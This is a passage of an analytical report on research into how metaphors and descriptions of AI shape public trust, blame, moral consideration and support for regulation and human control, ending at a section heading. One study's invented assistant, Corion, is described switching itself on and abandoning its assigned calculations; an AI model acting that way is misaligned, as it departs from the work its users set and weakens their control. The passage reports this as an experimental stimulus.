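A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, compared metaphors with literal wording and found an average correlation of 0.07 between metaphor use and attitude change. A meta-analysis by Van Stee (2018), which Flusberg and colleagues summarise in their 2024 review, found a correlation of 0.09. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled 91 experiments on political topics, with 34,783 participants, and found an effect size (*d*) of 0.11.

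Comparing these figures requires converting the correlations to d with the formula d = 2r / √(1 − r²), which assumes groups of equal size.

| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Average effect | As *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sopory and Dillard | Studies published from 1983 to 2000 | r = 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Van Stee | Studies from 2001 to 2015 | r = 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Brugman and colleagues | Political experiments from 2000 to 2017 | d = 0.11 | 0.11 |

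All three averages are below 0.2, the conventional mark for a small effect. An average of 0.11 means that a random reader of the metaphor would give a higher rating than a random reader of the plain text about 53 times in 100. The 2024 review relies on the same three meta-analyses and cites no newer one. The three analyses are not fully independent, since the last two cover many of the same years.

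Some metaphors have larger effects than the average. Sopory and Dillard found a correlation of 0.42, a large effect (*d* ≈ 0.93), when a text used a single, novel metaphor early on to describe something familiar. That fits the finding that "beast" and "virus" had an effect in the first sentence of a crime report but not in the last. But they tested seven characteristics that might alter the effect, and when several are combined, the result for the best combination is usually partly due to chance.

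Results also varied more in the political experiments than chance would explain. Brugman and colleagues included only experiments with a non-metaphorical version, which excluded the 2011 crime experiments but not those by Steen's team. Their average therefore measures the difference between a metaphor and plain language. Two metaphors with opposite effects could differ from each other by twice as much, so a difference of 0.2 between "war" and "race" would be compatible with an average of 0.11.

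### Metaphorical words and metaphorical concepts

Brugman's team divided the experiments into two kinds. In 55, the researchers changed metaphorical words, for instance by describing the euro crisis with "under fire" and "casualties". In the other 36, the text followed the logic of a metaphor, with or without metaphorical words. An election report with a "strategy frame", for example, treats politics as warfare by focusing on the candidates' tactics for winning, even if it uses no war words.

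The average effect was 0.04 for metaphorical words and 0.22 for metaphorical concepts. Both effects and the difference between them were statistically significant. For concepts, the effect was about half as large on science and education topics, including climate change, as on other topics (0.11 versus 0.23).

The figure for words is the better guide to what a metaphor does when the facts stay the same. A report about tactics gives readers different information from a report about policies. If people become more cynical after learning that a candidate attacked an opponent to gain votes, they may be reacting to that fact and not to any comparison with war. Brugman's team also decided whether such a frame was metaphorical by looking up its name in a dictionary, which doesn't establish that readers thought of a war or a game. The results therefore don't show that metaphors work well as long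 as they go deep enough.

Concepts matter when researchers design a text about AI. Replacing "tool" with "servant" once changes only the wording. An article that describes the system taking orders, obeying them and being punished for disobedience would probably have a larger effect, but it would also contain new claims about what the system does.

A text can also extend a metaphor without adding facts, at least in principle. A review by Flusberg and colleagues describes experiments in which people read that Congress was passing fewer bills because the parties were "fighting a battle" or "playing political theater". They then chose between two remedies, one suited to each metaphor. Across this and three other problems, the matching remedy had an advantage of 7.8% when the remedies used plain wording and 13.4% when they continued the metaphor, for example with a "truce" or a closing curtain.

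In the political experiments, metaphors had a larger average effect on beliefs (0.29), such as how serious a threat is, than on attitudes (0.10), such as support for a policy. For metaphorical words alone, the averages were 0.27 and 0.03. The belief estimate for words rests on 16 studies and is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.48. Effects on intentions were not significant, and none of the studies measured political behaviour.

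A metaphor for AI is therefore more likely to change risk judgments, which are beliefs, than rights judgments, which are attitudes. Control judgments include both beliefs about whether AI can be controlled and attitudes about whether it should be. The telecom fraud experiment fits this pattern, because the "enemy" metaphor affected perceived severity but not support for action.

### Signs of publication bias

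Journals are more likely to publish significant results, and small studies need large effects to reach significance. If many small studies with weak results stay unpublished, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Brugman and colleagues found this pattern. They also found an average effect of 0.13 in journal articles, compared with 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, where the plausible range included zero. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 100.

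Other checks were more reassuring. A method that estimates how many studies are missing estimated that only one was, and adding it left the average at 0.11. The significant results also tended to be well below the 5% threshold. Many results just under it would suggest that researchers had tried different analyses until one gave a significant result.

Brugman and colleagues concluded that publication bias may have inflated their average somewhat. This seems fair, and a true average a little below 0.11 would not be surprising.

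### How many readers a study needs

With *n* readers in each of two groups, chance typically moves the difference between their averages by √(2/n) standard deviations, which is called the standard error. To be significant at the usual 5% level, an observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that mark, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

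d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Solving for *n* gives the number of readers per group:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

For an effect of 0.2, this is 15.68 / 0.04, or 392 readers per group. For 0.1, it is 15.68 / 0.01, or 1,568. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many readers, because the formula squares *d*. The last column of the table gives the chance that a study with 100 readers per group would produce a significant result.

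| True effect (*d*) | Comparable average from the political experiments | Readers needed per group | Chance of significance with 100 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Metaphorical words | 9,800 | 6% |
| 0.1 | All metaphors, or attitudes alone | 1,568 | 11% |
| 0.2 | Metaphorical concepts | 392 | 29% |
| 0.29 | Beliefs | 186 | 54% |

With 100 readers per group, a study of an average metaphor will therefore miss the effect about nine times in ten. If the true effect is 0.1, a significant result will exaggerate it almost threefold or more. If the true effect is 0.04, about one in five significant results will point in the wrong direction.

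A null result from such a study is just as uninformative. Even if the two groups have identical averages, the margin of error runs from about −0.28 to 0.28. That range includes every average effect in the table except the one for beliefs, which falls just outside it.

Researchers who can't recruit thousands of readers can ask for opinions before and after the text, as Gaele's team did. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first one cuts the number of readers needed by about half, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The drawback is that people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, a concern Thibodeau and Boroditsky raised in discussing crime.

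By these standards, Hinić's study, with groups of 179 and 131, had about a 14% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. The 2017 climate study was much larger. If its 3,000 readers were split equally among the three wordings, each group would have about 1,000, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.13.

In one experiment from *A CRISPR New World*, a study of attitudes to human gene editing, about 1,250 people each read one of five metaphors for genetic modification. Their support for the research did not differ significantly between metaphors. With roughly 250 readers per metaphor, the experiment could have missed small differences, but probably not a difference of 0.3 or more between two metaphors. Half of the versions also mentioned possible risks, and these lowered support. On a scale from −3 to 3, support averaged 1.43 among people who read about the risks and 1.87 among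 those who did not, an effect size of about 0.34. Gene editing is a fairly new subject, so people might have less settled opinions on it than on crime, yet the choice of metaphor still had no detectable effect on their support.

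## What Americans say AI is like

Cheng and colleagues let people choose their own metaphors for AI, whereas the researchers who studied crime, climate change and gene editing chose the metaphors that people read. From May 2023 to August 2024, with a few months missing, they recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?", and each person completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". To keep out answers written by a chatbot, they disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's. This left 11,790 valid metaphors.

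Asking how AI *works* probably encouraged comparisons with machines and minds. Someone who thinks of AI as a servant when deciding who should control it might still answer "a search engine" to this question, because "servant" doesn't explain how a chatbot produces its replies.

### Sorting and scoring the answers

A language model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then sorted about 80% of the answers into 50 groups. The researchers merged related groups until they agreed on 20 "dominant metaphors". For example, they combined a group about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients, and called the result "synthesizer". They then added leftover answers to the most similar groups. The published counts for the 20 groups cover 90% of the answers.

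The percentages depend on how the researchers merged groups of answers. "Tool" accounts for 10% of the answers, but search engines, computers and libraries have their own groups. Together with tools, they make up 32%.

Cheng and colleagues also scored each answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, a language model estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For warmth, they took a list of words that psychologists had rated as warm or cold, and subtracted the average embedding of the cold words from that of the warm ones. This gives a direction from cold to warm, and the score is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the answer:

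warmth = cos(answer, warm words − cold words)

The score is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The competence score is calculated the same way, using words for competent and incompetent.

This method can score thousands of answers, but it scores some of them wrongly. Among the examples Cheng and colleagues published, "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" both have positive warmth scores. Random mistakes like these largely cancel out in an average over that many answers, but they make a single score unreliable.

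### Tools, brains and a few gods

The table shows the groups closest to the tool, servant, partner and deity frames, along with "brain" and "thief".

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Example | Trend, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | "a very smart scientific calculator" | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | "an external brain you can access" | No clear change |
| Assistant | 8% | "a good to average personal assistant" | More common |
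| Genie | 4% | "it can create positive and negative things" | No clear change |
| Friend | 2% | "a genius friend" | More common |
| God | 1% | "It knows everything" | More common |
| Thief | 0.5% | "It's basically plagiarism" | No clear change |

None of the 20 groups is about servants or slaves. The closest is "assistant", which includes employees. Its published examples are about delegating tasks and tolerating mistakes. An assistant can be closer to a servant or to a partner, and other researchers have studied this ambiguity among users of voice assistants.

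Supernatural beings, including figures from folklore such as fairy godmothers, made up 6% of the answers. Genies, wizards and fortune-tellers were more than three times as common as gods.

People who compared AI to a god emphasised its knowledge. One participant imagined a deity with enough data to make decisions on a grand scale, but without "the empathy and morality that keep decisions fair". In arguments about superintelligence, by contrast, the main concern about a godlike AI is that nobody could control it.

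Most comparisons were favourable. On average, every group scored above zero for both warmth and competence, except "thief", which scored below zero for warmth. Even people who compared AI to an unexplored realm wrote more about discovery than danger.

### Changes from 2023 to 2024

Over the period, the human-likeness Americans attributed to AI rose by 34% and the warmth by 41%, while the competence fell by 8%. People more often compared AI to teachers, friends, assistants, children, robots and gods, and less often to computers, search engines, mirrors and synthesizers.

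The 41% increase in warmth is hard to interpret. Warmth scores run from −1 to 1, and if the average is near zero, even a small increase is a large percentage. For instance, a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 is a 40% increase. The trend for god metaphors is also uncertain, because only about 12 people a month compared AI to a god.

The makeup of the sample also changed. In May 2023, 74% of participants were white and 50% were men. The share of men had fallen to 38% by January 2024, and the white share to 56% by February. Women and non-white participants gave more human-like comparisons on average, so part of the increase may come from the change in the sample.

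Cheng and colleagues' own figures don't support their description of the sample as nationally representative. Only 2.7% of participants in May 2023 were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults, and most later months had even fewer. About two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly twice the national share. The study also found that older participants trusted AI more, but "older" meant over 37, and very few of that group were retired.

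### How well a metaphor predicts trust

After giving a comparison, participants rated how strongly they believed AI would be accurate, benefit most people and be safe to use. The study measured trust as the average of these ratings. It measured willingness to adopt AI as the average of five more ratings, about relying on its information, depending on its decisions, telling it about themselves, sharing their feelings with it and letting it use their data.

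The researchers then used regression, which predicts one measure from several others. If someone guesses that everybody has average trust, the guesses will be wrong by some amount. The "variance explained" is the percentage by which the regression reduces the squared errors. Cheng and colleagues added their predictors in three steps:

| Predictors | Trust | Willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Month, AI use, gender, race and age | 12% | 10% |
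| The 20 metaphors | +3 points | +2 points |
| Human-likeness, warmth and competence | +6 points | +5 points |
| Full model | 21% | 18% |

The last column adds up to 17% because of rounding.

Cheng and colleagues write that the metaphors and scores together explain 75% more of the variation in trust than demographics and use alone. This is correct, but it makes the contribution sound larger than it is. The share explained rises from 12% to 21%, which leaves 79% unexplained. The 3 points from the metaphors correspond to a correlation of about 0.17 for all 20 metaphors combined (0.17² ≈ 0.03).

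In the full model, which included scores for warmth and competence, people who compared AI to a "god" or "brain" tended to trust it more, and people who compared it to a "thief" tended to trust it less. Those who chose "assistant", "friend", "teacher" or "library" also tended to trust AI more, but only before the researchers added the warmth and competence scores. People who compared AI to a friend may therefore have trusted it more mainly because they saw it as warm.

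The scores add more than the metaphors, perhaps partly because they measure the same opinion as the trust questions. They appear to cover the whole answer, including the reason after "because". One participant called AI a thief "created to steal jobs". With that answer, the participant had already given an opinion on whether AI will benefit most people, one of the three trust questions.

### Does "god" produce trust?

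Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish cause and effect, so the data can't show that a company would win trust by presenting its product as godlike. They still come close to this kind of causal inference when they recommend "tool" as a more accurate description than "genie" or "god" and warn designers that figurative language may affect users' behaviour.

Existing trust could account for the whole correlation between trusting AI and calling it a god. Suppose that 1,000 of 2,000 people already trust AI, and that calling it a god changes nobody's mind. If 2% of those who trust AI call it a god, compared with 0.5% of the others, that makes 20 trusting people and 5 others. So 80% of those who call AI a god trust it, compared with half of the whole group.

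Religion could explain it too, because religious people may think of God more readily and may also differ in how much they trust AI. The regression doesn't include religion, politics or education. It does include AI use, but the measure is a list of eight AI tools, one of which, Anthropic, is actually a company. Two people with the same use score could also have had very different experiences with AI.

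Americans' concern about AI did not visibly fall as warmer comparisons became more common. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked people in the US how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. In August 2023, 52% were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% in August 2024 and 52% in June 2026. This is only weak evidence that warmer comparisons don't make people more favourable to AI, because concern is not the opposite of trust and other events may have made people more worried.

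Psychologists have run experiments that prompt people to think about God before they judge AI, which is a better way to look for an effect on trust. Even if that effect exists, it wouldn't show what people think about control or rights, because Cheng and colleagues asked about neither. Their closest question was whether people would depend on AI's decisions, and someone could do so and still want to be able to turn the AI off.

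Trusting AI doesn't seem to make people oppose regulation either. In the metaphor study, frequent use was the strongest predictor of trust, yet Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that even the heaviest AI users overwhelmingly want more regulation. They may trust the software but not the companies. According to Gallup, only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

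### Surveys on control and regulation

The best recent evidence on control comes from a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). AP-NORC recruits people at random instead of relying on volunteers. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that only 18% of surveys of public opinion on AI did this, among those whose recruitment method was known.

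Three other sources asked more specific questions: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The last surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people volunteer to join. Quotation marks in the table show original wording.

| Survey | Date | Question | Answers |
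|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | How important should "keeping AI under human control" be for the government? | About 80% extremely or very important |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | Should the most powerful AI systems have a guaranteed "off switch"? | 86% agree, 6% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
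| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Navigator Research | Published 21 October 2026 | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Who should "take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence (AI)"? | 52% federal government, 15% states, 33% not sure |

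Large majorities want human control and regulation, but the exact percentages call for some caution. People tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, and an off-switch seems to have no downside. Quinnipiac's question is a harder test of support because it mentions one. The Annenberg question offers no way to oppose regulation, so its answers can't show how many people want regulation at all.

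Survey answers can depend heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The ban was chosen by 63% when the only alternative was no regulation, but by 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. That 42-point difference is far larger than the effect of any metaphor in the crime experiments.

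All six questions in the table are about what people *should* do. There is less evidence on whether Americans think they *can* keep control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither result shows how many Americans expect to lose control, because people can worry about something they consider unlikely.

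The AI Policy Institute came closer, but it combined two judgments in one statement. It found that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Respondents who thought the risk was serious but distrusted Congress had no good answer.

Democrats and Republicans seem to differ more on how risky AI is than on whether humans should control it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reported in September 2026 that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. AP-NORC found in the same month that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control a priority. A metaphor that made Republicans more worried about AI might therefore have little effect on their support for controlling it, which is already high.

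### What people picture when they hear "AI"

In 2025, Americans split about evenly when Ipsos asked whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", with 42% agreeing and 41% disagreeing. Responses were much more negative when Pew asked about AI in daily life that June, with 50% more concerned than excited and 10% more excited than concerned.

Second Raven offered an explanation in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* It put the Ipsos statement to 500 adults on 30 October 2025, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had in mind. Most were thinking of chatbots, but others were thinking of search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or some futuristic technology. About 64% considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time, while the rest also considered effects on society, such as job losses.

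| What people considered | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society as well | 31% | 39% |

So people gave nearly opposite answers to the same question depending on what they had considered. But this is a correlation too. People who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify their answer, especially as the interviewer asked for their reasons afterwards. Second Raven's participants were also much more positive than those in the original Ipsos poll, with only 20% disagreeing.

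Another, simpler explanation for the contrast between Ipsos and Pew is that Ipsos asked people to weigh benefits against drawbacks, while Pew asked about feelings and let them say they were equally concerned and excited, as 38% did. A careful test would change only the description of AI. Dreksler and colleagues describe a similar test from 2018 in which researchers swapped "AI" for "robots" and found little difference in the answers. But that question was about which applications use the technology, not whether people approved of it.

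A more precise description of AI might matter more. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that wants limits on advanced AI, asked separately about "expert-level" and "superhuman" systems. Most people thought that expert-level AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Someone who likes today's chatbots could agree with the Ipsos statement and still give either answer.

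## AI described as a tool, an agent or a feeling being

In October 2018, Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Obvious, a Paris art collective, had produced it with a machine-learning program trained on old paintings, apparently using code that a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online. Christie's told the public that an artificial intelligence had created the portrait and that it was "not the product of a human mind", but members of Obvious had chosen the image, printed it and marketed it. Obvious kept the money and did not share it with Barrat.

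*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used this case to study whether the description of an AI system affects who gets credit and blame. Its main experiment assigned the descriptions at random.

### Credit and blame for a portrait

About 320 people, recruited on Mechanical Turk, read about an AI system involved in making a picture. In one version, a human artist used the AI as a tool. In the other, the AI was an artist that acted independently, and the text gave it human traits. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction house or led to a fine for breaking copyright law.

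Readers rated the responsibility of the AI and four human parties: the artist who trained the program, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, the curator who selected the picture, and the crowd of people whose work the program had learned from. They also divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans. The table shows how "agent" readers' answers differed from "tool" readers' answers. The effect sizes (*d*) are calculated from the published test statistics.

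| Party | Responsibility | Share of the award or fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Higher (0.29) | Not included |
| Artist | Lower (0.38) | Lower (0.60) |
| Technologist | Higher (0.35) | Higher (0.49) |
| Curator | No clear change | No clear change |
| Crowd | No clear change | No clear change |

In this experiment, anthropomorphic language increased the blame readers gave the technologist and reduced it only for the artist. Some critics had feared that such language would let everyone involved avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. Across both versions, readers still held the artist more accountable than any other human. If blame shifted the same way with the hospital rota, the nurse who used the software would look less responsible and the company that built it would look more responsible.

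These effects are larger than most in the crime experiments, but the two versions differed in more than wording. An artist who uses a tool does more of the work than one whose AI acts independently, so readers who believed the AI acted independently had a good reason to give the artist less credit. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the AI's behaviour and the human-like language together, and that either could have produced the result. They also tested only one kind of AI art, two years before ChatGPT came out.

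Later work on blame supports part of this result but doesn't solve the problem. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more when they perceive it as having a mind. In one of its experiments, some participants read about an AI called Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar, has situational awareness and makes intentional decisions, while others read about "the AI" or "the algorithm". But Tony had a name, a hobby and added abilities, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

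People may still hold an AI responsible when it is called a tool. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared car warning systems that used AI with purely mechanical ones. People held the AI system partly responsible for accidents, along with the driver, even though it only gave warnings. They did not do this with the mechanical system.

### AI "employees" on the organisation chart

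Companies now describe their own software in a similar way to an agent. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents (here meaning software that can carry out tasks itself as well as answer questions) on its organisation or workflow charts.

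*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) criticises the label "tool" for implying that a company can adopt agents without reorganising any work, and "teammate" for suggesting a relationship between equals and making it unclear who is accountable. Wiles and colleagues ran the best experiment so far on whether these labels matter in practice. They gave managers five documents containing deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers checked budget documents, and human resources managers checked job descriptions.

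The documents were the same for everyone, but the introduction described one of three sources:

- An AI tool that the manager had recently started using.
- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- Alex, a human employee with the same position on the chart.

The researchers scored each review from 0 to 1 with a measure called F1. It combines recall, which is the share of the errors that a manager found, with precision, which is the share of the manager's corrections that were right:

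F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if a manager flags five passages in a document with ten errors, and four of the flags are correct, the manager has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 score of 0.53.

Managers could also ask for another reviewer. In the version with money at stake, this request earned them money if they had found less than half of the errors and lost them money if they had found most of them. Finally, they divided 100% of the responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leaders and the AI.

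The table compares "AI employee" with "AI tool" for the 813 managers who finished the task and passed an attention check. The last column covers only managers whose companies already had AI agents on their organization charts.

| Outcome | Effect of "employee", all managers | Effect where AI is already on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1) | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer | 46% → 49% | 50% → 72% |
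| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 59% → 57% | 51% → 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% → 17% | 19% → 27% |

Across all managers, none of the differences was significant. With about 270 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.24, so it may have missed a small one. But the label did not greatly change how carefully the average manager checked the work.

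The effects in the last column are much larger. Wiles explained them to HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, with the example of "calling your spreadsheet Steve". Someone who did that might start to think Steve had made the mistake, whereas the user of an ordinary spreadsheet would take the blame. Wiles and colleagues argue that the label has this effect only where a company has already made it official.

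They may be right, but this part of the evidence is weaker. If companies with AI on their charts made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, the last column covers about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each description. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, and the significant effects it finds will tend to be overestimates. Bedard registered the experiment in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026) just before it began, but the public entry doesn't list a separate analysis of these companies, and the detailed plan is not public.

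The claim also requires the label to affect these managers differently from the others. That difference was statistically significant for review scores and requests for another reviewer. If the label had the same effect in both kinds of company, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100 for review scores and less than 1 time in 100 for requests. The difference was not significant for the shifts in responsibility, where the figures were about 6 and 7 in 100, above the usual threshold of 5 in 100.

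Companies with AI on their charts also tend to be larger and keener on AI. The researchers tested company size, industry and the manager's own use of AI as explanations for the pattern, but none reproduced it. But they did not randomly assign companies to put AI on the chart, so some other difference between the companies might be responsible.

The rise in requests for another reviewer under the "employee" label may be reasonable. Managers at these companies who read the "tool" version found only 37% of the errors on average, so most of them should have asked for help. Although managers who read the "employee" version checked the work less well, the label raised the share who correctly decided whether to ask for help by about 17 percentage points.

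BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarizes an article by several members of the team, leaves out the distinction between companies. It reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was an "employee", and readers could easily conclude that this applied to managers in general. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* is more accurate because it reports that the overall differences were insignificant before turning to the smaller group.

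One question came close to measuring judgments about control by asking managers how much authority their company should give AI systems. Among "tool" readers at companies without AI on the chart, 41% favoured letting AI make at least some decisions without human intervention. The "employee" label raised this share by about 6 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was about the same at companies with AI on the chart. The label therefore did not clearly change how much freedom managers wanted to give AI, though it may change how people supervise it.

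The introductions had the same problem as the art experiment, though to a lesser degree. In the "tool" version, the manager had drafted the documents with software they had only recently started using, while in the "employee" version they had been drafted by ALEX-3, which had been on the team for six months. It makes sense to check a new tool's work more carefully than that of an assistant with a longer record, whatever either is called.

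In an experiment from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague, then rated their own responsibility for a bad outcome. The researchers predicted that people would take more responsibility when working with the AI. Because the experiment varied the partner and not how the AI was described, it can't show what happens when a company calls the same AI a colleague.

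### Corion, the assistant that enjoys a breeze

Calling an AI an "employee" suggests that it acts independently and perhaps also has feelings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) studied these two ideas separately in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, using four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans. They defined autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel.

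Participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time. When a breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on and abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. The version without autonomy stayed off until someone turned it on. The sentient version felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze and stayed content for a long time afterwards, while the version without sentience felt nothing.

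Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. After that, they answered questions about Corion's mind and about AI in general:

- *Mind perception* was how far they thought Corion could think and feel.
- *Moral treatment* was their agreement with statements such as that robots and AIs deserve respect.
- *Scope of justice* was whether they thought fairness applies to robots and AIs.
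- *Perceived harm* was how harmful they thought AI might be, for example to future generations.
- *AI caution* was their support for bans on advanced developments, such as AI-enhanced humans.

The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256 people) varied only sentience. The third (741) and fourth (1,451) combined them, so that Corion could be autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth also removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they had clashed with people's existing understanding of the words.

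The table gives effect sizes (*d*). Those for experiments 3 and 4 are calculated from the published test statistics. An asterisk marks a non-significant result, and "≈ 0" means less than 0.1 in either direction.

| Outcome | Autonomy, experiments 1, 3 and 4 | Sentience, experiments 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | 1.47, 0.82, 0.71 | 2.14, 2.49, 1.97 |
| Moral treatment | 0.44, 0.22, 0.24 | 0.24\*, 0.41, 0.28 |
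| Scope of justice | 0.33, 0.14\*, 0.18 | 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 |
| Perceived harm | 0.28, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.32, ≈ 0\*, ≈ 0\* |
| AI caution | 0.12\*, ≈ 0\*, ≈ 0\* | 0.30, −0.15, ≈ 0\* |

People readily believed what they read about Corion and inferred other traits from it. Those who read that it had feelings thought it more autonomous, by 1.64 standard deviations in the second experiment, although the text didn't mention autonomy. Those who read that it was autonomous thought it more sentient, by 1.30 standard deviations in the first experiment. Participants in a pilot study listed free will among the capacities of a sentient being, which suggests why the two ideas are hard to separate.

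Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did, but the results only narrowly support this. When the experiments are weighted by size, the average effect on moral treatment is about 0.32 for sentience and 0.25 for autonomy, and autonomy had the larger effect in the two smaller experiments. In the largest experiment, an assistant with neither capacity received clearly less moral consideration than the others, but one with both did not receive significantly more than one with either alone. This suggests that either capacity gives people enough reason to think AI deserves decent treatment, and that having both adds little.

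The paper's general conclusion that sentience "changed reactions more" is based on a meta-analysis of all four experiments, with average effects of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages combine large effects on what people believed about Corion with much smaller effects on their moral and political views, so they greatly overstate how much either description affected answers to the questions that matter for policy.

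Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, though the effect shrank each time. Sentience raised it only in the second, where participants also inferred that a sentient Corion was autonomous. When the text dealt with autonomy separately, sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. This suggests that people were worried about a machine's ability to act independently rather than its ability to feel.

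The story about overtime may have affected the moral results, because it makes an assistant with feelings look like a victim. This could increase sympathy for AI more than a neutral description of its day would. Since everyone read the same story, the experiments can't show how large the effects would have been without it.

### Feeling threatened and wanting a ban

Reading about an autonomous Corion made people see AI as more harmful but did not make them more likely to support bans. Reading about a sentient Corion raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news about AI after the release of ChatGPT, or the labels, might explain the reversal. The effects were weak, so chance is also a plausible explanation.

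In the four experiments, people who saw AI as more harmful were also more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. As with trust in a godlike AI, a third factor, such as a general dislike of technology, could explain the correlation.

But the experiments could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose that the whole correlation exists because perceived harm increases support for bans. The expected effect of autonomy on that support is then its effect on perceived harm multiplied by the correlation:

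- Experiment 1: 0.28 × 0.51 ≈ 0.14
- Experiment 3: 0.24 × 0.45 ≈ 0.11
- Experiment 4: 0.11 × 0.58 ≈ 0.06

The first experiment found an effect of 0.12, almost exactly as large as expected, but had too few participants for it to be significant. Each of the three experiments had less than a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The two larger experiments found smaller effects than expected, which is some evidence that fear of AI doesn't fully translate into support for bans, but not strong evidence that fear and support are unrelated.

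Someone could also reasonably fear autonomous AI without supporting these particular bans. A ban on AI-enhanced humans has little to do with an office assistant that turns itself on. People who want safety tests or an off-switch may still consider a ban excessive, as the AI Policy Institute's survey suggests. And learning about one unusual assistant may not change someone's view of AI policy in general. In the pooled political experiments, metaphors similarly affected beliefs more than attitudes.

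None of the policy questions covered whether people should be able to switch Corion off, restrict what it does or give it orders, even though the autonomous Corion could start itself and change its own goals. The experiments therefore provide evidence on judgments about risk and, through moral consideration, something close to rights, but very little on judgments about control.

### Changing the words and changing the facts

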